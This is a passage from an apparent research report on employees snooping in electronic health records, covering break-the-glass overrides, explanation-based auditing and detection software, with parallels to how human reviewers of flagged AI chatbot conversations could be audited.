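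Unauthorized access by employees caused about a quarter of breaches of protected health information in the United States, according to earlier work by Jiang and Bai that Jiang and colleagues cite. This is a share of incidents, so it does not show how many employees snoop or how many patients they affect. The Yakima guards' access to 419 patients' records counts as one breach, as would hackers' theft of a million records. The figure also excludes undiscovered snooping.

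The number of known incidents depends heavily on how well hospitals detect them. By November 12, 2026, health organizations across the UK had sent the ICO just over 300 reports of unauthorized access that year. A single American medical center had found 444 offenders in seven months. The two numbers count different things, since one report can cover dozens of employees, but the center is unlikely to have had a worse problem than the UK's entire health system. More likely, its software found incidents that many British hospitals would have missed.

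Caldicott Guardians are the senior staff responsible for patient confidentiality in British health and care organizations. In UKCGC's *Initial survey findings*, only 12% of those surveyed had responded to an incident of inappropriate access in the previous 12 months. Some of the others may work in small organizations where snooping is rare. But the National Data Guardian heard that organizations may see only part of the problem, and concluded that its true scale is unknown.

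A hospital that checks more thoroughly for snooping can appear to have a bigger problem than other hospitals. The Nottingham trust asked other trusts for their numbers, and the early replies indicated that it had more data breaches than comparable trusts, according to the *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026). By then it had spent more than a year auditing its logs, so the higher number could reflect more snooping or more thorough checking.

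### How cases come to light

The *First Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) recounts how a lawyers' letter led the Nottingham trust to discover its problem. In the autumn of 2024, more than a year after the attack, lawyers for the victims' families asked another trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare, whether its employees had opened the victims' records. Some of those employees worked in the Nottingham trust's emergency department, so Nottinghamshire Healthcare passed the question on. The Nottingham trust audited its systems, found no access by Nottinghamshire Healthcare staff, and closed the case on November 29.

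In December, Nottinghamshire Healthcare realized that one doctor worked for both trusts. At the hospital the doctor was temporary staff and had no line manager, so the data protection office was unsure how to investigate. Meanwhile, senior doctors at the two trusts were asking about the same person through another channel. Until February 2025, no one had pulled the full logs for the three victims who had died. The doctor had opened all three records on June 19, 2023, during a night shift.

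The trust's Caldicott Guardian then checked who else had accessed the records. On February 12 he told the ICO that he had found 20 to 30 probable cases of improper access. A week later an anonymous email warned the trust that the Daily Mail knew, and the trust wrote to the families the next day.

Much of this evidence had presumably been in the logs since the summer of 2023. The attack was national news, but the trust had relied only on its normal procedures to watch the victims' records. After the discovery, it began auditing those records every two weeks.

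The number of people under suspicion rose each time the trust widened its search. It first extended the investigation to the three survivors, and by May 2026 it had sent 61 people to formal investigation over access to the survivors' records. Its early audits had covered only five of its 455 computer systems, the ones used across all specialties. When it audited those five more thoroughly and added four others, it found another 50 people whose access to the dead victims' records needed checking, and 542 for the survivors' records. Many of the 542 may have had good reasons for their access, because the survivors were still receiving treatment.

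The other cases came out in different ways, and some much sooner.

| Case | What brought it to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Bellflower | The hospital's network monitoring | Less than five weeks after the birth |
| London Clinic | A breach report from the clinic to the regulator | About two months after the princess's admission |
| UCLA | The hospital's own checks, press reports and complaints from two celebrities | Up to three years for the earliest snooping |
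| Nottingham | A question from the families' lawyers | About 20 months after the attack |
| Yakima | A breach report from the hospital to HHS in February 2018 | Not known |

Kaiser and the London Clinic had an advantage, because anyone could have predicted which record their staff would be tempted to open. A hospital can put a well-known patient on a watch list and check every access to the record by hand, but it can't do this for everybody. Journalists also have little interest when a neighbor reads an unknown patient's record.

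Ordinary patients therefore depend mostly on someone becoming suspicious. The National Data Guardian heard that detection is often reactive, and that some incidents are discovered only when a patient raises a concern or a colleague notices something wrong. Some organizations have software that flags unusual access but don't always have enough trained staff to investigate the alerts.

Patients who suspect nothing can still benefit from someone else's complaint. HHS investigated UCLA because of complaints involving two celebrities and found that employees had looked at many other people's records. Outside pressure may also explain why the Nottingham case is so well documented. Few patients' cases lead to a public inquiry, but this attack did, and the inquiry repeatedly asked the trust for written statements about its investigation.

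### What OpenAI's Project Lily shows

Cox's report on Project Lily, the OpenAI program for rating ChatGPT's replies, shows how much someone reading a conversation can learn about a user whose name is hidden, and how that material can leak. The report does not describe snooping or safety review.

The contractors could see a summary of the user's "memories", details that ChatGPT had kept from earlier chats, above the prompt. According to Constantin, the summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where in the world they might live. OpenAI warns in its description of Privacy Filter, the software meant to remove personal information first, that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A contractor who came across a friend's prompt might well recognize the friend.

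Cox and his colleagues at 404 Media saw real prompts as well as internal documents, so some users' words reached people whom OpenAI had never assigned to read them. Whoever showed the prompts to the journalists may have wanted to inform the public, a very different motive from that of someone who sells a celebrity's medical record. But someone with a worse motive could have disclosed prompts in the same way.

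The public learned about the program through the press, much as it learned about UCLA. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. It pointed to a help page only after the story was published. Anthropic told the outlet that it uses human review to improve its models only for users who have turned that setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first.

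### Which hospital patterns could recur in safety review

Curiosity about people in the news seems to be the hospital pattern most likely to recur among safety reviewers. If a man who committed a widely reported attack had discussed it with a chatbot, his conversations would be at least as tempting as the Nottingham victims' records, and probably far more revealing. Some reviewers would have a proper reason to read them, but others might simply want to know what he wrote. A celebrity's chats could also attract buyers, as Fawcett's medical records allegedly did.

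Reviewers could easily snoop on relatives and former partners if they could search by name or email address, but it should be harder if they can open only the conversations assigned to them. Most of the companies have not published enough to show which is true. The Nottingham doctor worked for two organizations and had no manager at one of them. A reviewer employed by an outside contractor could fall into a similar gap in supervision between that firm and the AI company.

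The biggest difference from hospitals may be in how snooping is discovered. Hospital patients know that they have a record and roughly who might want to read it. If a reviewer reads a ChatGPT user's conversation and dismisses the flag, the user may never learn that anyone looked, and so has no reason to complain. The reviewer's colleagues could still notice the snooping, or the company could find it in its logs. But if no case of a snooping reviewer became public for years, that would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

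## When staff can override access limits, how often do they do it?

In the Norwegian hospitals that researchers have studied most closely, staff overrode access limits for roughly one in six of the records or documents they opened. Very few overrides were for emergencies. Most seem to have been for routine work that normal permissions did not cover, such as answering another doctor's question about a former patient. When staff override limits this often, the log of overrides becomes too long for anyone to check, and snooping can go unnoticed.

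### Why hospitals don't simply lock the records

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to health records, compares hospitals with railway signaling and nuclear plants. Those systems refuse access when there is doubt, but a hospital's system has to allow it. This is because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, according to the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (Røstad, 2009), since a patient's diagnosis and ward can change during a stay.

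Staff also move around. At the University Hospital of North Norway, doctors on call get a wider role that opens records across departments, according to *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen). If the system wrongly denies such a doctor access, the patient's condition may worsen, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) lists death as a possible consequence.

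Tight access limits interfere with work. Hystad cites a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing tasks. In a later survey of 206 hospital staff, 37% said they had postponed work because of access controls, and 25% had given care without first looking at the patient's record. The researchers did not establish why, and slow logins may have contributed.

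### Blocking in advance or checking afterwards

A hospital can block improper access in advance, or it can let staff in and check later. Blocking protects privacy better when it works, because the person never sees the record, but the software has to know beforehand who will need which record. Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle argue in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems* that no set of rules can anticipate every circumstance. They would let medical staff authorize their own exceptions and justify them afterwards.

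In this design, the computer confirms who the user is and checks only basic permissions. Suppose a patient named Alice registers with Dr. David, who keeps a log entry of the registration. Later, the hospital's privacy officer notices that he has read her file and asks him to justify it. He submits the entry with a formal proof that hospital policy lets doctors read their own patients' records, and software checks the proof. If Alice had never been his patient, he would have no entry to submit.

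Checking afterwards only works if somebody asks, and Dr. David can't unlearn what he has read. It can also harm care. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, 5.1% and 14.7% of staff said knowing about the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work.

Most hospitals combine the two approaches, blocking what they can predict and checking the rest. In a draft revision of its standard on audit trails for health records, the international standards body ISO calls log analysis "the primary means of ensuring access control" in unforeseen or emergency cases. Microsoft can rely more on blocking when it reviews flagged prompts, because most reviews can wait for a manager's approval.

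### Break-the-glass, step by step

The usual compromise is break-the-glass access, which lets staff open a restricted record immediately, but they must give a reason and their access is checked later. The name refers to fire alarms behind glass. Anyone can reach the alarm in an emergency, but breaking the glass leaves a trace.

Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, added break-the-glass to a formal model of role-based access and tested the idea at Hospital São João in Porto, Portugal. A 2005 law required extra protection for genetic information, so the hospital authorized 11 doctors to read reports that contained it. Any other doctor had to go through an override:

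1. The doctor selects a report from a list that does not show which reports contain genetic information.
2. The system checks the doctor's login and whether the doctor is one of the 11.
3. If not, a warning explains that the report contains genetic information and that the doctor is not authorized to read it.
4. The doctor either leaves or gives a reason, from a menu or in their own words.
5. The report opens.
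6. The system logs the session, the report, the time and the reason. It also logs attempts that the doctor abandoned at the warning.
7. Each week, the hospital's clinical board receives an email listing the unauthorized accesses, and a database records that someone has read the email.

Other systems add more restrictions. According to Hystad, common ones are requiring users to retype their password, opening only part of the record, and closing it after a set time. Dekker and colleagues mention a 2004 design by Rissanen, Firozabadi and Sergot that finds the right authority after each override and tells them to audit it, which is faster than Porto's weekly email.

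Riksrevisjonen found that an override lasted one hour at Oslo University Hospital and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. At the second hospital, when one person gave a reason and overrode the limit, the record also opened to many other employees for the whole 24 hours, in both physical and psychiatric care, even though they had given no reason themselves.

During the first eight months in Porto, doctors outside the authorized group overrode the access limit 562 times and turned back at the warning 448 times. They opened genetic reports 14 times for every 100 on file, down from 25 in the same months of the previous year, before the warning existed. Ferreira concluded that break-the-glass prevents access that the hospital would not otherwise have stopped.

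The rates imply that completed openings rose from about 480 to 562, as the number of genetic reports roughly doubled from 1,909 to 3,979. But attempts stayed at 25 per 100 reports, which suggests that the warning did turn people back. Some of them had probably selected a genetic report without knowing it. Others may have needed the report and given up, but the log has no field for this.

### How often Norwegian staff override

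*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined logs from a hospital whose record system relied heavily on overrides. It found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was so large, and the reasons given for overrides so uninformative, that checking it for misuse was not feasible.

Røstad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway, and Hystad reports the figures. Staff there had an emergency override and a general override for any other legitimate need that normal permissions had missed. In one month they used the general override 54,096 times, which made up 17% of all record views, and the emergency override 67 times. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a 2008 project by Engum found that the general override accounted for about 15% of the documents staff opened.

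In a master's thesis comparing ways of controlling access, Magnussen and Stavik concluded that overrides could bypass almost every security measure in the role-based systems they studied. They also found that hospital staff used overrides extensively in everyday work.

### Norway's alternative: access that follows a treatment decision

Since 2001, Norway's standard for health records has called for decision-based access. This means a clinician gets access to a patient's record because someone has decided on care for that patient, not just because the clinician works on the right ward.

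Hystad quotes an example from the standard. A surgeon, Kari Ås, operates on Per Spellmann and orders a check-up for the following year. The order goes into Spellmann's record and permits reading whatever the check-up requires. A year later another doctor, Ola Normann, opens the record and indicates that he is doing the check-up, and the system logs his access under that order. If Spellmann had asked for part of his record to stay closed without his explicit consent, Normann would have to get that consent before reading that part.

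DIPS, the most widely used record system in Norwegian hospitals, checks for events such as an admission, a planned visit or a referral awaiting assessment. If there is one at a unit where the user has access, the user can open the record without giving a reason. Otherwise, the user can choose a reason from a menu, which staff call the green-light override. In emergencies, the user can use the blue-light override and type a reason. A flag on an AI conversation could serve the same purpose as an admission or a planned visit does in DIPS.

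Magnussen and Stavik simulated role-based and decision-based access. They found that a large hospital with role-based access could not feasibly check its whole override log, and that checking even a few percent of the entries would take a lot of work. They concluded that decision-based access would probably improve matters and save staff a lot of time.

Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway switched to decision-based access in October 2012, when its record system had 6,576 users. Hystad obtained the override logs for August and September 2013, when staff overrode the limits 33,577 times.

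| Reason selected | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Inquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Document requests from public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Seven other menu reasons | 4,323 |
| Emergency (blue light) | 180 |

Overrides were clearly not rare under decision-based access, but it may have reduced them. Hystad gives no count from before the switch. The hospital had also granted wider normal permissions than it first intended, partly because staff found constant overrides cumbersome. The narrower permissions would presumably have led to even more overrides.

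Hystad also asked 18 users and 17 system administrators about the problems, in several rounds of questionnaires. The users' two highest-ranked complaints were that too few events opened records automatically and that the menu had too few reasons matching their real ones. They also complained about insufficient training and having to override too often. Some felt that overriding put them under suspicion and surveillance, as if they were doing something illegal. The 13 users who completed the last round agreed only weakly on the ranking, so the order means little.

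### What the stated reasons are worth

An auditor who suspects snooping will look first at the reason the employee gave for opening the record. When Riksrevisjonen tested the record systems of four large Norwegian hospital trusts in 2014, all of them accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason.

Menus prevent this, but staff told Riksrevisjonen that the preset reasons fitted their work badly, so an honest employee may have to pick an inaccurate one. At Sørlandet, the most common choice was internal control or quality assurance, which could describe many kinds of access. Some of the staff who chose it may have been checking quality, but others may have taken the first option that worked. Engum found that a third of the staff who overrode limits most often at Rikshospitalet did not consciously choose among the reasons.

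Among other improvements, Hystad's users wanted to set a standard reason once for every record they opened. This would save clicks, but the reason field would then contain no information about any particular access.

The Porto doctors' reasons were somewhat better. In 232 of the 562 overrides, they selected urgency. In another 146, they selected a statement that they ought to belong to the authorized group, which is an objection to the rule and doesn't explain why they needed that report. In the remaining 184, they typed their own reason. In 44 of these they wrote that they were the patient's doctor, and in 30 that they had ordered the test. A hospital can check both claims against its records, which it can't do with "urgency". In 19 cases, doctors wrote that they already belonged to the authorized group, but the system should have let members straight in, so either those doctors or the hospital's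 list was wrong.

### Do staff stop noticing the warning?

People who see the same warning many times a day may start to click through it without reading. There is little direct evidence that this happens with record overrides. Engum's project included interviews with 17 Rikshospitalet employees who overrode often. About half called the warning irritating, and the other half said you get used to it. Getting used to a warning is not quite the same as ignoring it, but together with the finding about unconscious choices, it suggests that staff may ignore the warning.

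In Porto, by contrast, people backed out after 44% of the warnings. Doctors who completed overrides there did so about four times each in eight months, while the average secretary at Sørlandet overrode about ten times a month. A warning may well keep its effect when people see it rarely. But doctors in Porto could also have turned back because the warning was new, because it concerned genetic information, or because the clinical board received a list of the accesses. A hospital could test whether frequency matters by showing the same warning at different rates to different groups of staff, but no published study appears to have done this.

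### Does frequent override point to bad permissions?

Hospital staff can reasonably argue that they make these overrides because the normal permissions are badly designed and they are only trying to do their jobs. Much of the evidence supports them. At Sørlandet, secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. Secretaries made about a third of all overrides. They often handle letters and document requests, which can arrive long after a patient has gone home and the automatic access has ended. If curiosity were the main cause, it would have to be much stronger among secretaries than among doctors, which seems unlikely.

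The reasons Røstad found in the logs also describe ordinary work. Røstad recommended adding six of them to the menu, including referrals, requests from patients or relatives, and outpatient visits. Another was for patients who were on the ward but not registered correctly in the administrative system, so staff could not open their records. DIPS's standard menu has equivalents for four of the six, but Sørlandet's users still wanted more. A longer menu makes the log more accurate but does not reduce the number of overrides. To reduce it, the hospital would have to grant access automatically for more kinds of events.

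The defense explains the overall number of overrides, but it doesn't show that any particular override was legitimate. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, 17.6% and 13.6% of staff admitted reading patients' records without a professional reason. The surveys didn't cover whether they had used an override. If only 1% of Sørlandet's nearly 17,000 monthly overrides were snooping, that would be about 170 cases a month, and a snoop could select "quality assurance" like everyone else. Badly drawn permissions therefore make snooping harder to detect, even if almost everyone who overrides them is honest.

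If each check took five minutes, checking every override at Sørlandet would take about 1,400 hours a month, the work of roughly nine full-time employees. The hospitals that Riksrevisjonen examined did far less checking than that. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten a year. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether the trusts discovered snooping.

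Emergency overrides are much easier to check because there are few of them. Sørlandet had about three a day, and the Bergen trust reviewed its log of them every month. If a hospital changed its normal permissions to cover routine work, its log of all overrides could be similarly short, and each entry would deserve more suspicion.

But a hospital can also reduce overrides by giving everyone wider normal access. Norway's health inspectors criticized this practice after inspecting the Bergen trust in 2008 and finding that it had granted wide permissions partly to avoid overrides. An employee with wide permissions can snoop without seeing a warning or giving a reason. So a fall in overrides is good news only if the hospital has also kept normal permissions close to what each employee's work requires.

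## Can a log show why a record was opened?

A log entry can't show why someone opened a record, but a hospital can often infer a likely reason by matching the entry against its appointments, orders and notes. Two computer scientists at the University of Michigan used this method to find a likely reason for more than 94% of one day's accesses. But most of that day's accesses were by people reopening a record they had opened before, and the method treats every such access as explained. It did much worse when someone opened a record for the first time, and the researchers did not test it on known cases of snooping.

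### An explanation is a path through the database

The Norwegian hospitals asked staff why they opened a record and got many vague answers. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, proposed looking for the reason in a hospital's own data. They argued that legitimate access has a cause, such as an appointment or an x-ray, which is usually recorded elsewhere in the database.

In their example, a patient named Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave on January 3, 2010, and four people open her record.

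| Who opened it | When | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse Nick | January 3, 10:16 | Nick works with Dr. Dave, and Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave |
| Dr. Dave | January 3, 11:22 | Alice had an appointment with him |
| Radiologist Ron | January 3, 17:09 | Ron reviewed Alice's x-rays for Dr. Dave |
| Surgeon Sam | April 28, 14:29 | Sam operated on Alice after Dr. Dave referred her |

Alice would probably recognize only Dr. Dave's name. She would learn from the explanations what the other three were doing, and the hospital would not have to investigate them.

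Fabbri and LeFevre define an explanation as a path through the database that starts at the patient and ends at the person who opened the record. For Dr. Dave, the path has two links. The computer takes Alice's name from the log entry and finds her in the appointments table. It then checks whether the doctor in that appointment is also the user in the log entry. An appointment with another doctor would not explain Dr. Dave's access, because the path would not reach him.

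An explanation template is a database query that finds all paths of one kind. The template "the patient had an appointment with the user" explains Dr. Dave's access and could explain thousands of others. A query is a template if its matching conditions form a path from the log's patient field to its user field that passes through every table in the query and uses no link twice. For each access, the result is yes or no. Statistical detectors instead score how unusual an access or a user is, and these scores can be harder for a privacy officer to interpret.

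Some templates need extra conditions. One of the most important explains a repeat access, in which a user returns to a record they have opened before. It requires an earlier log entry with the same user and patient, so it has to compare dates as well as names.

Nurse Nick's path has four links, running from Alice to her appointment, then to Dr. Dave, then to his working group, and then to Nick. The appointment lists only the doctor, and the Michigan database had no table of who worked with whom, so the researchers had to infer the groups.

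### How the computer finds templates and working groups

An administrator could write all the templates by hand, but a hospital database is so complex that one person may not know every reason for opening a record. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore had the computer search for templates:

1. Start at the patient field in the log and list the tables that it links to, such as appointments.
2. Count how many accesses in the log match each partial path.
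3. Drop any path that matches too few. The cutoff in the Michigan test was 1% of accesses.
4. Add one more link to each remaining path and count again.
5. Save a path as a template if it reaches the user field.
6. Stop at a set length, and have an administrator review the templates.

Adding a link to a path never increases the number of matches, so the computer can drop a path once its matches fall below the cutoff without losing any template that would have reached it. A faster version builds paths from both ends and joins them in the middle.

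Suppose the log has only two entries, showing that Dr. Dave opened Alice's record and then Bob's. Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, while Bob had one with Dr. Mike, who works in the same department. The partial path "the patient had an appointment" matches both entries but doesn't connect the patient to Dr. Dave. If the next link requires the appointment to be with the user who opened the record, the resulting template explains only Alice's entry. If it instead requires the appointment to be with someone in the user's department, the template explains both.

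The cutoff removes coincidences, but also legitimate reasons that are rare. In Michigan, the computer found all but one of the templates the researchers had written by hand. It missed a doctor's visit with the patient, which explained too few accesses to meet the cutoff. A frequent path isn't necessarily a good reason either, so the administrator still has to review the list.

The researchers inferred working groups from which employees opened the same patients' records. A record opened by *n* people adds 1/*n*² to the strength of the tie between each pair of them. Their small example has four patients and four users, numbered from 0 to 3.

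| Patient | Opened by users | Added to each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 and 2 | 1/9 |
| B | 0 and 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 1/4 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 1/4 |

Users 0 and 2 share patients A and B, so their tie is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. Users 1 and 2 have an equal tie. Users 0 and 1 share only patient A, so their tie is 0.11, and the tie between users 2 and 3 is 0.25. A clustering program then looks for groups with strong internal ties and weak ties to each other. It puts users 0, 1 and 2 together and leaves out user 3.

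Dividing by *n*² also keeps a famous patient's record from distorting the groups. If 50 employees opened the record, it adds only 1/2,500 to each pair, so they would not look like a team just because they all opened it.

In Michigan, the program produced 33 top-level groups and then divided them into smaller ones. The researchers could not check the groups against real teams because the hospital had removed everyone's names. But the job codes in one group clearly matched the cancer center, and those in another matched psychiatric care. The psychiatric group included medical students on rotation there that week. Official department codes worked less well because the hospital gave doctors and nurses in the same unit different codes.

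### What the Michigan test found

The test used one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The hospital also supplied data on about 51,000 appointments, 3,000 visits and 76,000 documents, such as doctors' notes. Many of the accesses that this data could not explain came from departments that serve the whole hospital, such as radiology and pharmacy, so the researchers also asked for laboratory, medication and radiology records.

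Fabbri and LeFevre first tried four simple templates. Three covered patients who had an appointment, a visit or a document with the user, and the fourth covered repeat accesses. Together they explained 90% of the week's accesses. Adding the top-level working groups raised this to more than 94% on the seventh day, the only day the researchers tested the groups.

If that rate had held all week, up to about 270,000 accesses would have remained unexplained. At five minutes each, checking them would have taken 22,500 hours.

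Repeat accesses account for nearly all of the 90%. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, and each pair has only one first access, so the other 4 million accesses, or 89% of the total, must have been repeats.

Without the repeat template, the simple templates explained only about 11% of first accesses. Three-quarters of first accesses involved a patient who had an event in the database, but the event usually named a doctor, while the person opening the record was a nurse or someone else on the team. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the log covered only one week, so some "first" accesses must have been returns to records the user had opened before that week.

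The researchers then had the computer find templates in the first six days of the log, using all the data and the inferred groups. They tested the templates on first accesses from the seventh day. Recall is the share of real accesses that the templates explained.

| Links in the path | What the path typically connects | Templates found | Recall | Recall if the patient had a recorded event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
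| 2 | The patient and the user, through one event | 11 | 34% | 42% |
| 3 | The patient and the user, through two kinds of event | 241 | 51% | 65% |
| 4 | The patient and the user, through an event and a working group | 25 | 73% | 89% |

Much of the improvement came from having more data. With only appointments, visits and documents, two-link templates explained 13% of first accesses on the seventh day. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records raised this to 34%. A hospital that connected still more of its systems could presumably explain more accesses.

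The longer templates also made more mistakes. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre paired users and patients at random to create fake accesses, then added an equal number of these to the real ones in the log. Precision, the share of explained accesses that were real, was highest for two-link templates and fell as templates grew longer.

The added data reduced precision most for explanations based on working groups. With appointments, visits and documents, the precision of the top-level groups was about 93%. After the researchers added the other records, it fell to 66%, so about a third of the accesses that the templates explained were fake. This is probably because the new data included 242,000 medication records, which linked many more patients to each group. The researchers suggested using smaller groups for medications than for appointments.

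The departments with the most unexplained accesses were a nursing service that helps with intravenous lines, anesthesiology, health information management (the records office), and paging and information services. All four probably work with patients from across the hospital. When the nurses helped with an intravenous line, the data often contained no record of it. An auditor reviewing the unexplained accesses would repeatedly check the same honest employees, much as secretaries made many of the overrides at Sørlandet.

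### Why random pairs make an easy test

A randomly chosen employee and patient usually have no connection to each other. Only about one in 3,000 possible pairs appeared in the Michigan log. A randomly generated fake entry might pair a pediatric nurse with a man in the cancer center, and the database would connect them only by an unlikely coincidence.

Snoopers rarely choose records at random. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes monitoring software that can identify improper access to the records of coworkers, VIPs, family members and neighbors. Many hospital employees are treated where they work, so a curious colleague may belong to the same working group as the patient's doctor. The precision figures therefore show how well the templates reject access by strangers, and they would probably be lower for coworkers.

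The test also had no confirmed cases of snooping. The researchers counted every access in the hospital's log as real, including any that were improper, so an act of snooping that a template explained would have raised both recall and precision.

Many hospitals use rules that flag high-risk access, such as an employee opening the record of a relative or coworker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. Some of these high-risk patterns occurred more often than the researchers expected in theory. Five simple clinical reasons could explain at least 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses.

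That is far below 94%, although the two studies used different reasons and different sets of accesses. It shows that many accesses to coworkers' and relatives' records are legitimate, but that a smaller share of the accesses that most concern a privacy officer can be explained. The unexplained accesses weren't necessarily snooping, since five simple reasons can't cover all of a hospital's work.

### How snooping can count as explained

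Suppose a nurse opens her ex-husband's record on Monday. No path connects them, so the access is unexplained. When she opens it again on Tuesday and Thursday, the repeat template explains both accesses because she had opened the record before. An auditor who reviews only unexplained accesses would see just Monday's entry, and would miss all three accesses if they never got to it.

This matters because employees who snoop again usually return to the same patient, as they did in the trial of warning emails. Under a stricter template, a return visit would count as explained only if the first visit was also explained. All of the nurse's visits would then remain unexplained. But the simple templates explained so few first accesses that this rule would probably leave far more than 10% of the log for someone to check.

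Working groups can make improper access look justified in a different way. If all 12,000 Michigan users belonged to the 33 top-level groups, the average group would have about 360 people. A patient's appointment with any one of them could explain access by all the others. A cancer nurse could open a coworker's record out of curiosity about the coworker's tumor, and the access would count as explained if another member of the group was treating the coworker.

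At the extreme, Fabbri and LeFevre put the whole hospital in one group as a baseline, and this explained 81% of first accesses on the seventh day. But a patient's appointment with anyone then explains any employee's access to that patient's record, and their definition of an explanation was meant to exclude cases like that.

The Nottingham panel used shift patterns and lists of treating staff. Those lists include far fewer people than a working group that is inferred from a week of logs. A hospital could add shift data to its templates, but it would have to allow for staff who finish their notes after going off duty.

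A more general difficulty is that the basic appointment template doesn't compare the appointment date with the access date, so an appointment in January could explain an access in June. In Michigan, the risk was limited because the data covered only the weeks around the accesses. But strict time limits would cause false alarms. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri gave the example of a doctor who sees a patient and writes the note 24 hours later. An audit that evening could find no reason for the doctor to have been in the record.

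Even a correct explanation covers only why someone opened the record. A doctor with an appointment to treat a patient's sprained wrist could read that patient's old psychiatric notes, and the basic template would still explain the access.

### Explaining access by diagnosis

A hospital can also use a patient's diagnosis to judge which staff are likely to need the record. Duffy (2013), in *Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses*, built a tool that does this and ran it on logs from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. For example, a patient with a broken leg normally goes through reception, an examination, radiology and the fitting of a cast, so access by a radiologist would fit the diagnosis better than access by a psychiatrist.

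For each diagnosis, Duffy's Position Explainer calculates what share of the patients had their records opened by someone in a given job. If the share is above an adjustable threshold, the tool reports that the job is strongly associated with the diagnosis. This could help explain why staff who never have appointments opened a record. But it shows only that people in that job often open such records, and the employee may have had no part in the patient's care.

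Some jobs are associated with almost every diagnosis. At Northwestern, staff in the position labeled HIM (usually short for health information management) opened records from 93.7% of encounters, which are usually whole hospital stays. Staff in one review and quality position opened records from 52.4%. The tool would produce an explanation for almost any access by someone in the HIM position, whether the person was filing a document or reading about a neighbor.

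Rare diagnoses can also make the tool's results misleading. For one serious bone marrow disease, Duffy found 19 positions with a likelihood of 100%, but this may only be because the hospital had very few patients with the disease. If it had just one, every position held by someone who opened that patient's record would score 100%, even if that person was snooping.

Duffy's system also marks accesses in which the user changed a note or an order, on the theory that a snooper would avoid making changes that colleagues are likely to review. Such a change is a sensible sign of real work, but many people with a good reason to open a record only read it.

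### From research to hospital software

Fabbri later moved to Vanderbilt University and founded a company, Maize Analytics, to sell software based on the method. In *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses*, Fabbri (2017) reported that more than 300 hospitals and other health facilities were using the software. It looks for a connection between the patient and the employee, treats the access as appropriate if it finds one, and ranks the remaining accesses by how suspicious they are. According to Fabbri, it filters out 95% to 98% of accesses.

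These are the developer's own figures, and he did not report how much snooping was among the accesses that the software filtered out. A high filtering rate saves work, but it doesn't show that the software catches snooping, since accepting every access would filter out 100%. Filtering out 95% to 98% of Michigan's 4.5 million weekly accesses would still leave 90,000 to 225,000 to check, so the ranking largely determines which ones a person ever sees.

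The company changed owners in 2021 and again in 2022, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Daniel Fabbri, PhD, FAMIA*. The security company Imprivata now sells the software. Imprivata (2024) describes a version that combines explanations with machine-learning alerts. A privacy officer can enter a patient and a date range to see who opened the record. Each access has a risk score and is labeled as a warning, a reason or a notice.

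The privacy officer can assign a suspicious access to someone else to investigate. According to Imprivata's *Investigation Reviewer Guide* (2022), which UT Health San Antonio has posted for its staff, the software emails that reviewer a link to the investigation. An explanation template therefore mainly helps select which accesses a person should examine, and the hospital still needs someone to find out what happened.

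### Tracing a reading back to a flag

A company could explain a reviewer's access to a flagged AI conversation by linking the conversation to its flag, the flag to a case, and the case to the assigned reviewer. If the company records each assignment by name, it doesn't need to guess who works with whom. A safety reviewer's access without these links would be much more suspicious than unexplained access in a hospital, where so much legitimate work goes unrecorded.

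It is harder to explain why a reviewer read a user's other chats for context. A template would have to connect those chats to the flag through the user's account, so it would explain the reading of anything the user had ever written, including a chat from two years earlier about a divorce. Like the working groups in Michigan, it would cover both necessary reading and reading out of curiosity.

Time limits should work better for reviewing AI conversations than for hospital records. An AI company can record when a case opens and closes, and if a reviewer opens the conversation again after the case has closed, it can treat that access as unexplained. A hospital often can't tell when someone's need for a record has ended. For example, Surgeon Sam had a good reason to open Alice's record almost four months after her appointment with Dr. Dave.

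## How well do detection systems find snooping?

Detection systems find some snooping, but nobody knows how much they miss. Researchers have reported near-perfect scores on small sets of hand-picked or simulated cases. Improper access is much rarer in a full hospital log than in these test sets, so a detector with similar scores could still produce a hundred false alarms for every real case.

### What a low base rate does to the alerts

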